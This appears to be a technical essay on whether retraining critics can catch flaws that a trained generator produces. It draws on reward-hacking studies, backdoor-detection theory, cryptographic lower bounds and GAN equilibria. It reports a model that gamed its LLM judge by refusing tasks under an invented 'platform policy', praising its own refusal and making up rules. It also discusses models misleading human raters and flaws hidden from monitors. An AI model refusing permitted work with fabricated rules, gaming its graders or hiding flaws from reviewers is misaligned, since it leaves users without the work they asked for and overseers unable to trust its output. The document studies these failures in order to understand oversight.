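The question-answering results have since come under serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it never gave the reward models the passage. It gave the model under training only the first few hundred tokens, which left out the information needed for the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

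Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design because human judges often lack the full text too. Chandna's team accepts that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and disputes only how strongly Wen's experiment shows it.

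The failed replication fits the selection argument well. A model that can't see the relevant part of the passage can do little better than guess, so its drafts differ mainly in how persuasive they are, and training selects mostly for that. When the passage was available, the model could answer correctly, and training rewarded it for doing so. The programming result is less damaged, but its training setup cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

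### Critics that are themselves language models

Later experiments with learned critics found many exploits, often crude ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model as a reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and trained language models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, all the models ended up with high scores from their own judge and poor scores from the reference judge. Using larger judges only delayed this.

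Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better. The reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. But when the team read the output of one of the trained models, they found it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a short essay about personal habits, it refused on the grounds of "platform policy", wrote a line announcing the end of the response, praised its own refusal and then made up a rule that banned such essays. It did much the same in all of the more than 100 examples they checked.

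The reference judge kept giving high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. On a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A second critic is therefore weak protection if it shares the first one's blind spots. Although language models had trouble finding this flaw, a person reading the output would notice it almost immediately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the usual exploits when language models do the grading, and an attentive reader has a good chance of noticing those too.

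### Flaws that the generator never produces

Training can reinforce only what the generator produces. Rad and colleagues call this a "support barrier". In their equation, a type of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, training also has few chances to reinforce a very rare type. If a flaw turns up in one draft in a million and each training step uses 256 drafts, it appears about once every 3,900 steps.

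Before Lyu and colleagues taught their model any exploits, it produced one of the 14 known types in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In control runs without the teaching, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. The researchers multiplied how often the model produced each exploit by how often the critic accepted it. The exploit with the highest product took hold first in all 12 main runs where any did. The exploit that the critic accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of them. Training is therefore more likely to find a fairly common exploit that the critic accepts fairly often than a rare one that it always accepts.

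Training probably also favors simple tricks over subtle ones. A refusal that cites a fake policy works on almost any task, so every success strengthens the same habit. A subtle bug in one pull request usually depends on details of that code, so rewarding it teaches the generator little that carries over to other tasks. Hard-to-find flaws can spread this way only if a general habit produces them, such as ignoring rare inputs or writing code that is difficult to read. Simple tricks are easier to spot and label, so a retrained critic has a good chance of catching them.

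In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken hold in the original run, much as a developer might patch a critic. A different exploit took hold in each, only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had in the original run. In six runs, a second exploit spread after the first, and each time the critic accepted the second more often. Once an exploit makes up most of the generator's output, another can gain on it only by passing the critic more often. So selection seems to move the generator towards flaws that the critic misses more often, at least among those the generator already produces. The evidence comes from one small model and a list of crude exploits, most of them fixed phrases.

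Ordinary hard bugs are easily common enough for training to reinforce. If 2% of drafts contain one and 95% of those pass, each step's batch of 256 contains about five accepted examples. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took hold that started with fewer than about two. To spread, the bugs would still need to pass more often than the alternatives. It is less clear that obfuscated arguments like the physics trees would appear often enough, because people built those on purpose and nobody has measured how often a generator would write one by accident.

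## Can training give a critic anything that a computational lower bound forbids?

A retrained critic can eliminate a type of flaw if it rejects drafts with that flaw even slightly more often than sound ones. Where a computational lower bound holds, no critic of the given size can distinguish the two well enough for retraining to work.

### What the bound covers

Take a pull request that adds a table of numbers from which a program makes its security keys. In the sound version, the numbers are random. In the flawed version, the model that wrote the code stretched a secret 128-bit seed into the table with a pseudorandom generator, and anyone who knows the seed can predict the keys. Let D be the distribution that produces a sound or a flawed version with equal probability. A critic C reads the work z and either flags it or lets it pass. With Adv(C) for the critic's advantage on D, a lower bound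 has the form

for every circuit C of size at most s, Adv(C) ≤ ε.

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. A neural network with fixed weights is a circuit with the weights wired in as constants. Suppose a critic has 100 billion weights, reads 10,000 tokens and needs roughly 1,000 gates for each multiplication and addition. It then has about 10¹⁸ gates, a little under 2⁶⁰. Any reasoning it writes before answering adds more gates. If it makes random choices, some fixed set of choices does at least as well as the average, and those can be wired in too.

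The bound includes ε because a critic can always gain some tiny advantage. A critic that can try 2⁶⁰ seeds finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰. An advantage that small would not change the generator's behavior in any feasible number of rounds.

The bound covers every circuit up to size s, including critics that no known training method would find. Better data, a different optimizer or another hundred rounds can only change which of these circuits the developers get. The amount of computation used in training makes no difference, because s is the number of gates in the finished critic. A training run of 10²⁶ operations can produce a critic of 10¹⁸ gates.

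The bound applies only to new draws from D made after the critic is fixed, not to one particular item. For example, a tiny circuit that prints the two prime factors of RSA-2048 exists, although nobody knows how to write it down. Similarly, a critic could have memorised any single table. Hardness of this kind therefore requires many different instances.

It also matters which task the bound covers. A critic can easily tell that the factoring argument is wrong but can't feasibly say where. A bound on advantage is stronger because it rules out even telling flawed work from sound work.

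### Does training count as extra power?

Whether a computational lower bound applies to a trained critic depends on the kind of bound. Many hardness results concern programs that start without precomputed information. They may not apply to a trained critic, because its weights contain the results of an enormous computation on an enormous amount of data.

A uniform algorithm is a single finite program that handles inputs of every length. With circuits, there can be a different one for each input length. This is equivalent to giving a program an advice string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length form the class P/poly. *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) defines the class so that a single string αₙ has to work for all 2ⁿ inputs of length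 n. The definition places no limit on how hard it is to compute that string.

Advice can make an undecidable problem solvable. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. But if all inputs of length n ask about the nth program on some list, one bit of advice per length answers the question. Goldreich and Meyer (1996), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, show that the same gap exists for telling distributions apart. They construct a distribution that no algorithm can distinguish from uniformly random strings, although small circuits can.

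A critic's weights are advice in this sense. The objection therefore partly works against a bound on uniform algorithms, but it fails against a bound on circuits, which already allows for the best possible weights. Pérez-Guijarro (2024) notes in *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* that cryptographers often want security against attackers with advice.

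Labelled examples are also a limited way to obtain advice. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, define a class for problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with the help of a training set. They show that advice can always replace the training set:

1. Suppose the algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time on every input of length n.
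2. Run it 18n times with independent training sets and take a majority vote. The chance of a wrong answer on any given input is now at most 1/eⁿ.
3. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the chance of a wrong answer on any of them is at most (2/e)ⁿ, which is less than 1.
4. Some particular choice of training sets and random bits must therefore be right on every input. Write that choice down and use it as the advice.

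Pérez-Guijarro proves that a training set can't always replace arbitrary advice, so it is strictly weaker. The proof assumes that the distribution of examples is fixed in advance or easy to sample from. Without that condition, a teacher who knows the advice can encode it in the frequency of the examples, for instance by showing one example twice as often to signal a 1. Even then, the student learns nothing that couldn't have been hardwired into a circuit.

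### Why the critic could have made the examples itself

Many hardness assumptions are about uniform algorithms only, which would seem to leave room for training. But if the procedure for planting flaws is public and cheap, labelled flaws don't help there either:

1. Suppose that training on m labelled examples gives a critic advantage a on a fresh one.
2. Anyone can run the planting procedure m times with their own random choices. They know the labels because they planted the flaws.
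3. These home-made examples have the same distribution as the originals, so a critic trained on them also has advantage a on average.
4. Making the examples, training on them and then judging the fresh item is itself an algorithm, and it has never seen any of the generator's work. If no algorithm with that total budget has an advantage above ε, then a is at most ε.

For factoring, the training data might be a million products of two large primes, each labelled with its factors. These examples don't help factor a new product, because anyone could have made them by multiplying pairs of primes. Likewise, a critic's developers can pick a million seeds and expand them into labelled tables before the generator has written anything.

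Huang and colleagues point out that if an ordinary computer can produce the data efficiently, learning from the data solves nothing that the computer couldn't solve efficiently without it. The computing budget in the last step includes the training run, so if the critic trains for three months, it is not enough to assume that nobody can break a scheme with one day of computing.

The argument relies on the planter knowing the labels. When a generator makes an ordinary mistake, running it again produces more drafts but no labels showing which are flawed. Such labels can contain information that the critic could not have worked out. In the example of a library that behaves differently in production from its documentation, the critic can't find the problem by reasoning about the documentation, but a single labelled failure reveals it. A critic trained on that failure can catch the next pull request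 with the same mistake.

Data can also spare a critic an infeasible calculation. Huang and colleagues give an example from physics, in which a learner must predict the result of a quantum process that is generally hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. For inputs described by p numbers, however, the result is always a quadratic function with p² coefficients. A learner can predict it to within an average error of ε from a number of measured examples proportional to p²/ε². The measurements provide results that the learner would otherwise have to compute. A slow test suite or a month of use in production could provide a critic with labels in the same way.

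A generator might also reuse one secret key that its critic's developers don't have. The developers then can't make labelled examples themselves, so such examples would give the critic new information. How much the critic can learn from them depends on whether the pattern is learnable in feasible time.

### When the planter makes a mistake

Self-made examples are useless only against fresh instances, whose secrets have nothing to do with earlier ones. Real planters can fall short of this. Take the products 11,413 and 12,827. To factor either one alone, a person might try one prime after another. Given both, Euclid's algorithm finds their greatest common divisor in three divisions:

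- 12,827 divided by 11,413 leaves 1,414
- 11,413 divided by 1,414 leaves 101
- 1,414 divided by 101 leaves 0

The common divisor is 101, so the products are 101 × 113 and 101 × 127. The method is just as practical for numbers hundreds of digits long. It only requires two products that share a prime, not a fast way to factor.

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues tried this on real encryption keys in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012). They scanned the public internet and gathered 11,170,883 different RSA moduli, which serve as public keys and are each the product of two primes. Finding the common divisor of two 1,024-bit moduli took about 15 microseconds, so checking every pair would have taken 30 years. They used a faster method that multiplies all the moduli together and compares each one with the product of the rest. This took 1.3 hours on rented computers and cost about $5. It gave them the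 private keys of 0.50% of the web servers and other hosts that used TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages.

Nearly all the affected machines were devices such as routers and firewalls. Many had generated their keys when first switched on, before they had collected enough unpredictable data, so different devices generated the same prime. The method used by Heninger and colleagues broke the keys that shared a prime but made no progress on the others. Nobody was publicly known to have factored a well-made 1,024-bit modulus at the time, and the researchers saw no reason to doubt most keys that people generated on ordinary computers.

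A critic could learn the same trick from past examples. It would store the product of all the moduli it had seen and compute the greatest common divisor of that product and each new modulus. For 11 million moduli of 1,024 bits, the product would be about 1.4 gigabytes, which is smaller than the weights of many small language models.

How much memory helps depends on how many secrets the planter draws from. If the planter picks each secret at random from a pool of K, a critic that has seen m examples has seen a given secret with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵐ. That probability is 63% with a pool of one million and a million examples, but about 1 in 18 billion with a pool of 2⁶⁴ and a billion examples. A retrained critic will therefore fairly quickly beat a generator that plants flaws from a few hundred templates, but not one that calls a proper random number generator for each flaw.

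Repetition can also help without labels. Goldreich and Meyer's distribution produces few distinct strings, so repeats soon appear in a batch, even though no algorithm can recognize a string on its own.

### Work that carries over to the next instance

Two instances can have different secrets but share a public part that lets an attacker do most of the work in advance. This happened with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which relies on the difficulty of recovering an exponent. For example, dividing 5⁶ by 23 leaves a remainder of 8. Recovering the exponent 6 from 8 is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it with a large enough prime in place of 23.

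In the best known attack, nearly all the work depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 82% of the servers vulnerable to their Logjam attack shared a single 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, they could recover any exponent for it in about a minute. According to their conference slides of the same title, the preparation took 18 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores and another 120 hours on 288 cores, while each exponent took a median of 70 seconds on 36 cores. The preparation therefore used roughly 100,000 times as much processor time as recovering one exponent.

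In *NSA in P/poly*, Aaronson compares the roughly 2.5 gigabytes of stored results to an advice string that is hard to compute but unlocks a huge number of inputs. He reports an estimate that a 1,024-bit prime would take 45 million years of preparation on a single core, then about 30 days per key. RSA avoids this attack because each key needs its own modulus.

Training could help a critic in the same way, by spending computation once and reusing the results on every later review. A claim that no algorithm starting from scratch can find a flaw within a minute would be misleading here, because a trained critic doesn't start from scratch. A circuit bound accounts for this, since the 2.5 gigabytes of stored results count towards the critic's size, and a critic with room for them can break that prime. The critic needs to know in advance which prime the planter will use, but it doesn't need labelled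 examples. The planter can remove the benefit by choosing a new prime each time.

### What the bound leaves open

**More information.** The bound covers a critic that sees only z. If the critic also sees the generator's scratch work, and the secret seed appears there, it can trivially tell the two kinds of table apart. The generator's weights alone are less useful, because the seed may come from a random choice made during one particular run. Test runs can reveal how a program behaves in its real environment. A tool that only computes is effectively part of the critic and counts towards s, but one that looks up which library version is in production adds information. Developers provide all of this by giving the critic access, and retraining can then teach the critic to use it well, which may take a lot of practice.

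A lower bound for distribution D does not apply to flaws drawn from a different distribution. Retraining helps most with these flaws, because each round gives the critic examples from the generator's current distribution. If that distribution becomes one for which a bound holds, retraining on more examples from it stops helping.

Most theorems in this area guarantee that any polynomial-size critic's advantage eventually becomes negligible as n grows, but not that a particular n is large enough. For example, Heninger and colleagues mention a 768-bit modulus that others factored by 2009 after a distributed effort lasting several years. If an instance is too small, more computation can break it, through either a bigger critic or a longer review. Retraining can only bring a critic closer to the best circuit of its own size, though it may have a lot of room to improve because gradient training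 can miss patterns that a circuit of that size could find.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that secure pseudorandom generators exist. According to lecture notes from the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), researchers have shown hardness only in restricted models of computation, such as decision trees and small-depth circuits, and the general question remains open after more than 50 years. A new algorithm would remove the obstacle, and no theorem rules out a training run finding one. But learning to factor 2,048-bit products would be a major mathematical discovery, which ordinary retraining can't be counted on to produce.

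### When a critic can detect planted behaviour

Running the work under review is one of the most useful kinds of extra information. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what it can achieve. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. It concerns backdoors, which are changes that make a function misbehave on a secret trigger input. The functions answer yes or no, like a piece of code that decides whether to allow a login. An attacker and a defender play this game:

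1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the class. It must give the wrong answer on x\*, meaning a different one from f, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs, and then has to say which case it is.

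A class of functions is defendable if some detection method wins with high probability against every attacker, including one who knows the method. The defender's task is easier than ordinary code review because the defender already has the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier cryptographic results in which a defender who has the model but no such input can't feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor.

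The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, it could pick an f that answers yes only to x\* and an f\* that answers yes only to some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that answers yes to exactly one random input, along with a different random input to which it answers no. The defender could then do no better than a coin flip, even with unlimited computation.

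### Detection by learning

With unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible it is. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If it is d, the best achievable confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

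Suppose d = 100 and the backdoor affects at most one input in a million. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs. The chance that f and f\* agree on all of them is at least 80%. The defender then uses these answers alone to predict what the function should return on the suspicious input. If f and f\* agree on all the random inputs, the best predictor is wrong at most d/200,000, or 0.05%, of the time. The defender repeats this with new random inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, the chance of losing is about 0.15% or less.

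This works because a backdoor that affects so few inputs makes the function unusual for its class. A function learned from the backdoored function's typical behaviour will usually be less unusual, and it will disagree with the backdoored function at the trigger.

The predictor in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider what a polynomial-time defender can do. The same voting method works in polynomial time if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a fast algorithm can, with high probability, learn an accurate predictor from random examples, for any function in the class and any distribution of examples. For these classes, a defender that can learn what the work normally does can therefore also detect the planted exception.

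The reverse doesn't hold in general. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, although their construction assumes that every program can consult a shared table of random answers. They conjecture that such a class also exists without the table.

### Where detection fails, and what else can help

For general programs, the answer is no under two cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if both hold, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with similar size and identical behavior. An attacker can then change a program's answer on a single input, and no polynomial-time defender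 can do meaningfully better than a coin flip at detecting the change, even when given the full code and the trigger input.

Most real software lies between the easily learned classes and deliberately scrambled circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits are efficiently defendable. Such circuits are hard to learn under a standard assumption, so an efficient defence could not rely on learning the function and comparing its output with the circuit's.

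Decision trees show how that might work. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and the answers lead to a leaf that holds the result. A uniformly random input reaches a leaf k questions deep with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the original tree and the backdoored tree each have at most 1,000 leaves and may differ on at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ share of inputs. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Such inputs can be rare enough only if the depths of the two leaves add up to at least 60.

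The trigger was chosen at random after the original tree was fixed, so its leaf in that tree has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being 30 or more questions deep. In the backdoored tree, the leaf must then be more than 30 questions deep. The defender runs the suspicious input through the tree it received and raises the alarm if the input goes through 30 or more questions. This takes no more time than running the tree once, whereas learning the tree takes many examples.

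Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it is based on how the function arrived at its answer. It is hard to extend. They describe a logical formula in which a planted exception affects just one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual activity at the gates finds none. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the exception, but the defender must first find that form.

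Neither the voting method nor the depth check uses labelled flaws from earlier rounds. The defender gains its advantage by running or reading the function it is given. Retraining could still matter in practice, because a critic has to learn such methods, and work written by a language model doesn't come with a proof that it belongs to a class on which they work.

The random trigger is also an optimistic assumption for a critic that faces a trained generator, because the flaws that survive training may occur on exactly the inputs where the critic's checks are weakest. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about their motivating case, a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. In that case, the trigger depends on the model's architecture and training data, and a defence that relies on learning may repeat the process that caused the problem.

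They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits behind their negative result, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be hard to read in a looser sense. They also point out that developers have access to the whole training process, including the data, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In their own construction, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

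## What would the equilibrium of such training look like?

Even if no critic of feasible size can find certain flaws, training will settle on a generator that produces them only if they raise its reward. A small game with made-up payoffs illustrates when that happens.

Suppose that a flaw earns the generator b points more than sound work if the critic misses it. The extra might come from a shortcut that lets the generator finish a task it can't do properly. Any work that the critic flags costs the generator c points. The critic flags flawed work at rate p and sound work at rate f, so its advantage is p − f. On average:

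Flawed work earns b(1 − p) − cp.

Sound work earns −cf.

Flaws therefore pay whenever b(1 − p) > c(p − f). With b = 1 and f = 4%, the penalty needed to deter them depends heavily on p:

| Flawed work flagged | Penalty must exceed | Average loss on sound work at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 15 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 95 | 3.8 |
| 4% | no penalty is enough | |

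A tiny penalty deters a flaw that the critic usually catches. But if a missed flaw gains 1 point and the critic flags 5% of flawed work and 4% of sound work, the penalty has to exceed 95 points to deter the flaw. Sound work would then lose an average of 3.8 points to false alarms. If the critic flags both at the same rate, the penalty falls equally on both and deters nothing. A generator that can produce several kinds of flaw will therefore move towards those that the critic flags barely more often than sound work, as long as they gain about as much as the others.

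Making the critic more suspicious doesn't fix this. If p and f rise together, the gain from a flaw shrinks, but it reaches zero only when the critic flags everything. Suppose the critic can't tell drafts with the remaining flaws from sound ones, and loses 10 points for each flaw it misses and 2 for each false alarm. As long as it accepts some work, flawed drafts earn the generator more reward than sound ones, so their share grows. Once more than one draft in six is flawed, the critic does better by flagging everything than by accepting everything. The only equilibrium of this game is therefore a critic that rejects all work, and developers would stop using the critic long before it reached that point.

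If b is zero, undetectable flaws earn the generator the same reward as sound work. There is then an equilibrium in which the critic accepts everything, for any share of these flaws up to one in six. This happened in the illustration with 1,000 drafts, where hard flaws stayed at about 2% of the generator's work.

### What a limited critic can't see

The most developed theory of such equilibria comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing realistic images. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the critic, usually called a discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. If the critic has unlimited size, the generator can avoid detection only by matching the distribution of real images exactly. The goal of adversarial retraining is the same outcome, with sound work in place of real images.

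Actual critics have a limited number of parameters. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that this lets the generator win with a much poorer imitation. If the critic has N parameters, the generator can simply repeat items from a fixed list of roughly N/ε² real samples, and the critic's advantage will be at most about ε. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof works by counting:

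1. Draw m real samples and have the generator repeat them at random.
2. Take one particular critic. Its average score on the list is probably close to its average on all real samples, for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand people usually comes close to the whole country. The chance of a gap larger than ε shrinks exponentially with m · ε².
3. Tiny changes to a critic's parameters barely change its scores, so the number of meaningfully different critics is limited. It grows exponentially with N, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
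4. Once m is large enough compared with N/ε², it becomes very unlikely that even one of these critics can tell the list from the full distribution.

The last step covers every critic of that size at once, so retraining the critic on more samples doesn't help. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about computation. Arora and colleagues also construct an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The generator in this equilibrium mixes many simple generators, and the critic scores everything 1/2.

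A critic would also score everything 1/2 if the generator had learned the real distribution perfectly. So when a critic can't do better than guessing, the generator may have no flaws left, or it may have flaws the critic can't find.

This particular equilibrium poses little threat to code review. Arora and colleagues' method of merging the mixture into a single network takes on the order of N² parameters, so a critic with a billion parameters would require a generator with around 10¹⁸. Every item on the list is a real sample, so the output's only flaw is a lack of variety, and someone who compares many items will notice repeats. With N = 10⁹ and ε = 0.1, the list has about 10¹¹ entries, and the chance of seeing a repeat reaches 50% after about 370,000 draws.

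### Cheap forgeries

A small generator can also fool much larger critics, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* by building pseudorandom generators into neural networks.

A pseudorandom generator, like the one behind the table of security keys, is "local" if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. The cryptographer Oded Goldreich proposed a simple design. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, it works as follows:

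1. For each output bit, pick five positions in the seed at random. These choices are public and stay the same for every seed.
2. Take the first three of the five bits. Start with 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and with 0 otherwise.
3. Flip the result if the last two bits are both 1.

If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the first three contain two 1s, which gives 0, and the last two flip it to 1. Each output bit takes only a few operations to compute, but for a long seed, nobody knows a feasible way to recognise the whole string as non-random. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms, including linear-algebraic ones, can't break the design. They assume that there is a local pseudorandom generator whose output no polynomial-size circuit can tell from random, even though the output's length grows as a fixed power, greater than one, of the seed's length. Cryptographers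 widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Given the assumption, the theorem covers any target distribution that a small, shallow network can produce and that isn't concentrated on too few points. For each such target, there is another generator network with these properties:

- It has polynomial size, and its depth stays constant as the problem grows.
- No critic of polynomial size and depth has more than a negligible advantage at telling its output from the target. The critics are ordinary neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. They must also be polynomially Lipschitz, which limits how sharply the score can change when the input changes slightly.
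- Its output is nevertheless far from the target. The distance used here, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to move the outputs on average to turn one distribution into the other.

To prove this, Chen and colleagues turn the rule for each pseudorandom output bit into a tiny network. They use groups of these bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1, then feed those numbers into the network that normally produces the target from random numbers. If some critic could tell the result from the target, adding the same conversion steps to it would give a slightly larger critic that could tell the pseudorandom bits from truly random ones, which the assumption rules out. The result is still far from the target because m seed bits can produce at most 2ᵐ different outputs, and the target is spread over too many points for 2ᵐ of them to approximate it. Finally, they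 replace the seed bits with the continuous random numbers that GANs normally use.

Here the generator can be far simpler than its critics, unlike the generator in Arora and colleagues' equilibrium. When the target is a string of random bits, a constant-size network computes each output bit, while the critic may have any polynomial size. In the payoff game, p and f would be nearly equal for every feasible critic.

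### The experiment with 200 bits

Chen and colleagues also trained four critics, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, to distinguish random strings from the output of a generator of Goldreich's design. The generator turns a 50-bit seed into 200 output bits, so it can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵. A truly random string is therefore almost certainly one it could never produce. Yet on fresh strings, none of the critics beat one that always answers 1/2.

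But an instance this small is easy to break for anyone who knows the public positions:

1. Guess eight of the 50 seed bits. There are 256 possibilities.
2. Around 60 of the 200 output bits now have a guessed bit among their last two. For these, the flip no longer depends on two unknown bits at once, so the rule becomes a linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) in the other 42 seed bits.
3. Solve the equations. If the string came from the generator, the correct guess gives a solution. If the string is random, the chance that any of the 256 guesses gives one is well under 1%.

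A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. The four networks failed at a task that a short program does almost perfectly, so a computational lower bound doesn't explain their failure. The experiment is good evidence that gradient training can miss a pattern that a small critic could detect, which matters for retraining, but it is weak evidence about what feasible critics can do in principle. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer. With 1,000 seed bits and 4,000 output bits, the same method would have to guess around 100 bits, which means about 10³⁰ possibilities.

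### Why nobody has proved it outright

A proof that didn't rest on cryptography would be more convincing, but Chen and colleagues show that even a modest one would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. One such proof would show, without any assumption, that an explicit generator stretching m inputs to a little more than m log m outputs fools every constant-depth network only slightly larger than the output.

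A seed that produces a given string proves that the generator could have produced it, and checking the seed is fast. But any small circuit that usually decided correctly whether the generator could have produced a string would also be a critic that beats the generator. The proof that no such critic exists would therefore also prove that deciding this is hard for small circuits.

These are constant-depth threshold circuits, close relatives of neural networks. The best general bound that Chen and colleagues cite for them dates from 1997 and rules out only circuits barely larger than their input. A slightly stronger bound would prove that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which nobody has managed to do.

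So for now, any claim that no feasible critic can find some generator's flaws will rest on an unproven assumption or on a record of failed attempts to find them. The 200-bit experiment is a reason to be cautious about such a record, because its four failed attempts were little evidence of what a different critic could do.

### Which flaws could survive

The GAN theorem measures distance from a target, not harm. If no feasible test can tell forged images from real ones, the forgeries are probably good enough for most purposes. A flaw in a piece of work matters only if it does some damage, which limits how well it can be hidden.

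Suppose a deployment script crashes on 30% of flawed pull requests and 1% of sound ones. A critic that runs the script and flags every crash has an advantage of 29 percentage points. Any test for a symptom of flawed work can be used as a critic in the same way. So if no critic of size s has an advantage above ε, then the failure rate of any test that fits within size s is at most ε higher on flawed work than on sound work. A flaw that gets past every feasible critic must therefore cause harm that no efficient test can detect.

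One possibility is harm on rare inputs. If a bug affects one request in 10¹², a critic that tries a million random requests has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. A service that handles a million requests per second would trigger it about every 12 days. The critic could still find the bug by reading the code, unless the code hides it with something like the scrambled programs in the results on backdoors.

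The harm can also depend on information that the critic lacks. The table of security keys works properly until someone who knows the secret seed exploits the table, which takes only a short program.

Finally, the harm may appear only in a process too large for the critic to reproduce. A trading program might behave well in every simulation the critic can run and still destabilise a market when thousands of other programs react to it. A subtle error in a research report might become visible only after other laboratories have spent years building on it. These outcomes eventually provide labels for retraining, but only after the harm has occurred.

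For real critics, ε is also much larger than the negligible quantities used in cryptography. Suppose sound pull requests fail in use 1% of the time and flawed ones 1.1%. A million flawed pull requests would then produce 1,000 extra failures. But detecting the difference reliably from failures alone would take roughly 160,000 labelled examples of each kind, so a critic may have little chance of learning it.

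Everything above concerns flaws that no feasible critic can catch. After actual training, the surviving flaws would also include some that a critic of the same size could catch but the trained one doesn't, as with the 200-bit strings. This second group may well be larger, and better training methods or a different kind of critic could make the most difference there.

Chen and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that ordinary GAN training would ever produce their generator, and they suggest that training may tend to avoid such solutions. The same seems true of language models. A model can easily write code that calls a pseudorandom generator, but training would teach it to hide a flaw this way only if the reward favoured using the generator harmfully and the critic couldn't see how. Seeding a key generator badly is a fairly common programming mistake, but the critic can usually read the line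 that does it.

Their other caveat is that output may be good enough if no polynomial-time program can distinguish it from the target, because people and downstream applications presumably can't either. This is convincing for images but not for the table of keys, because the person who knows the seed is also a downstream user and has information that none of the tests had.

### Who should move first

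The theorems on GANs describe which outputs can fool a critic. Whether an equilibrium contains such outputs also depends on the order of play. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which the critic has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the generator sends it a message that always argues for "yes". The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem.

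| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The critic sees the problem before choosing its strategy (four versions) | The critic can choose a strategy that always gives this one problem's answer, so it learns no method for checking |
| The generator commits, then the critic, then both see the problem | The generator does best by sending messages that contain no information |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Reliable checking is an equilibrium, but so is a critic that ignores the generator |
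| The critic commits first, and the problem appears afterwards (two versions) | Every equilibrium is a reliable method of checking |

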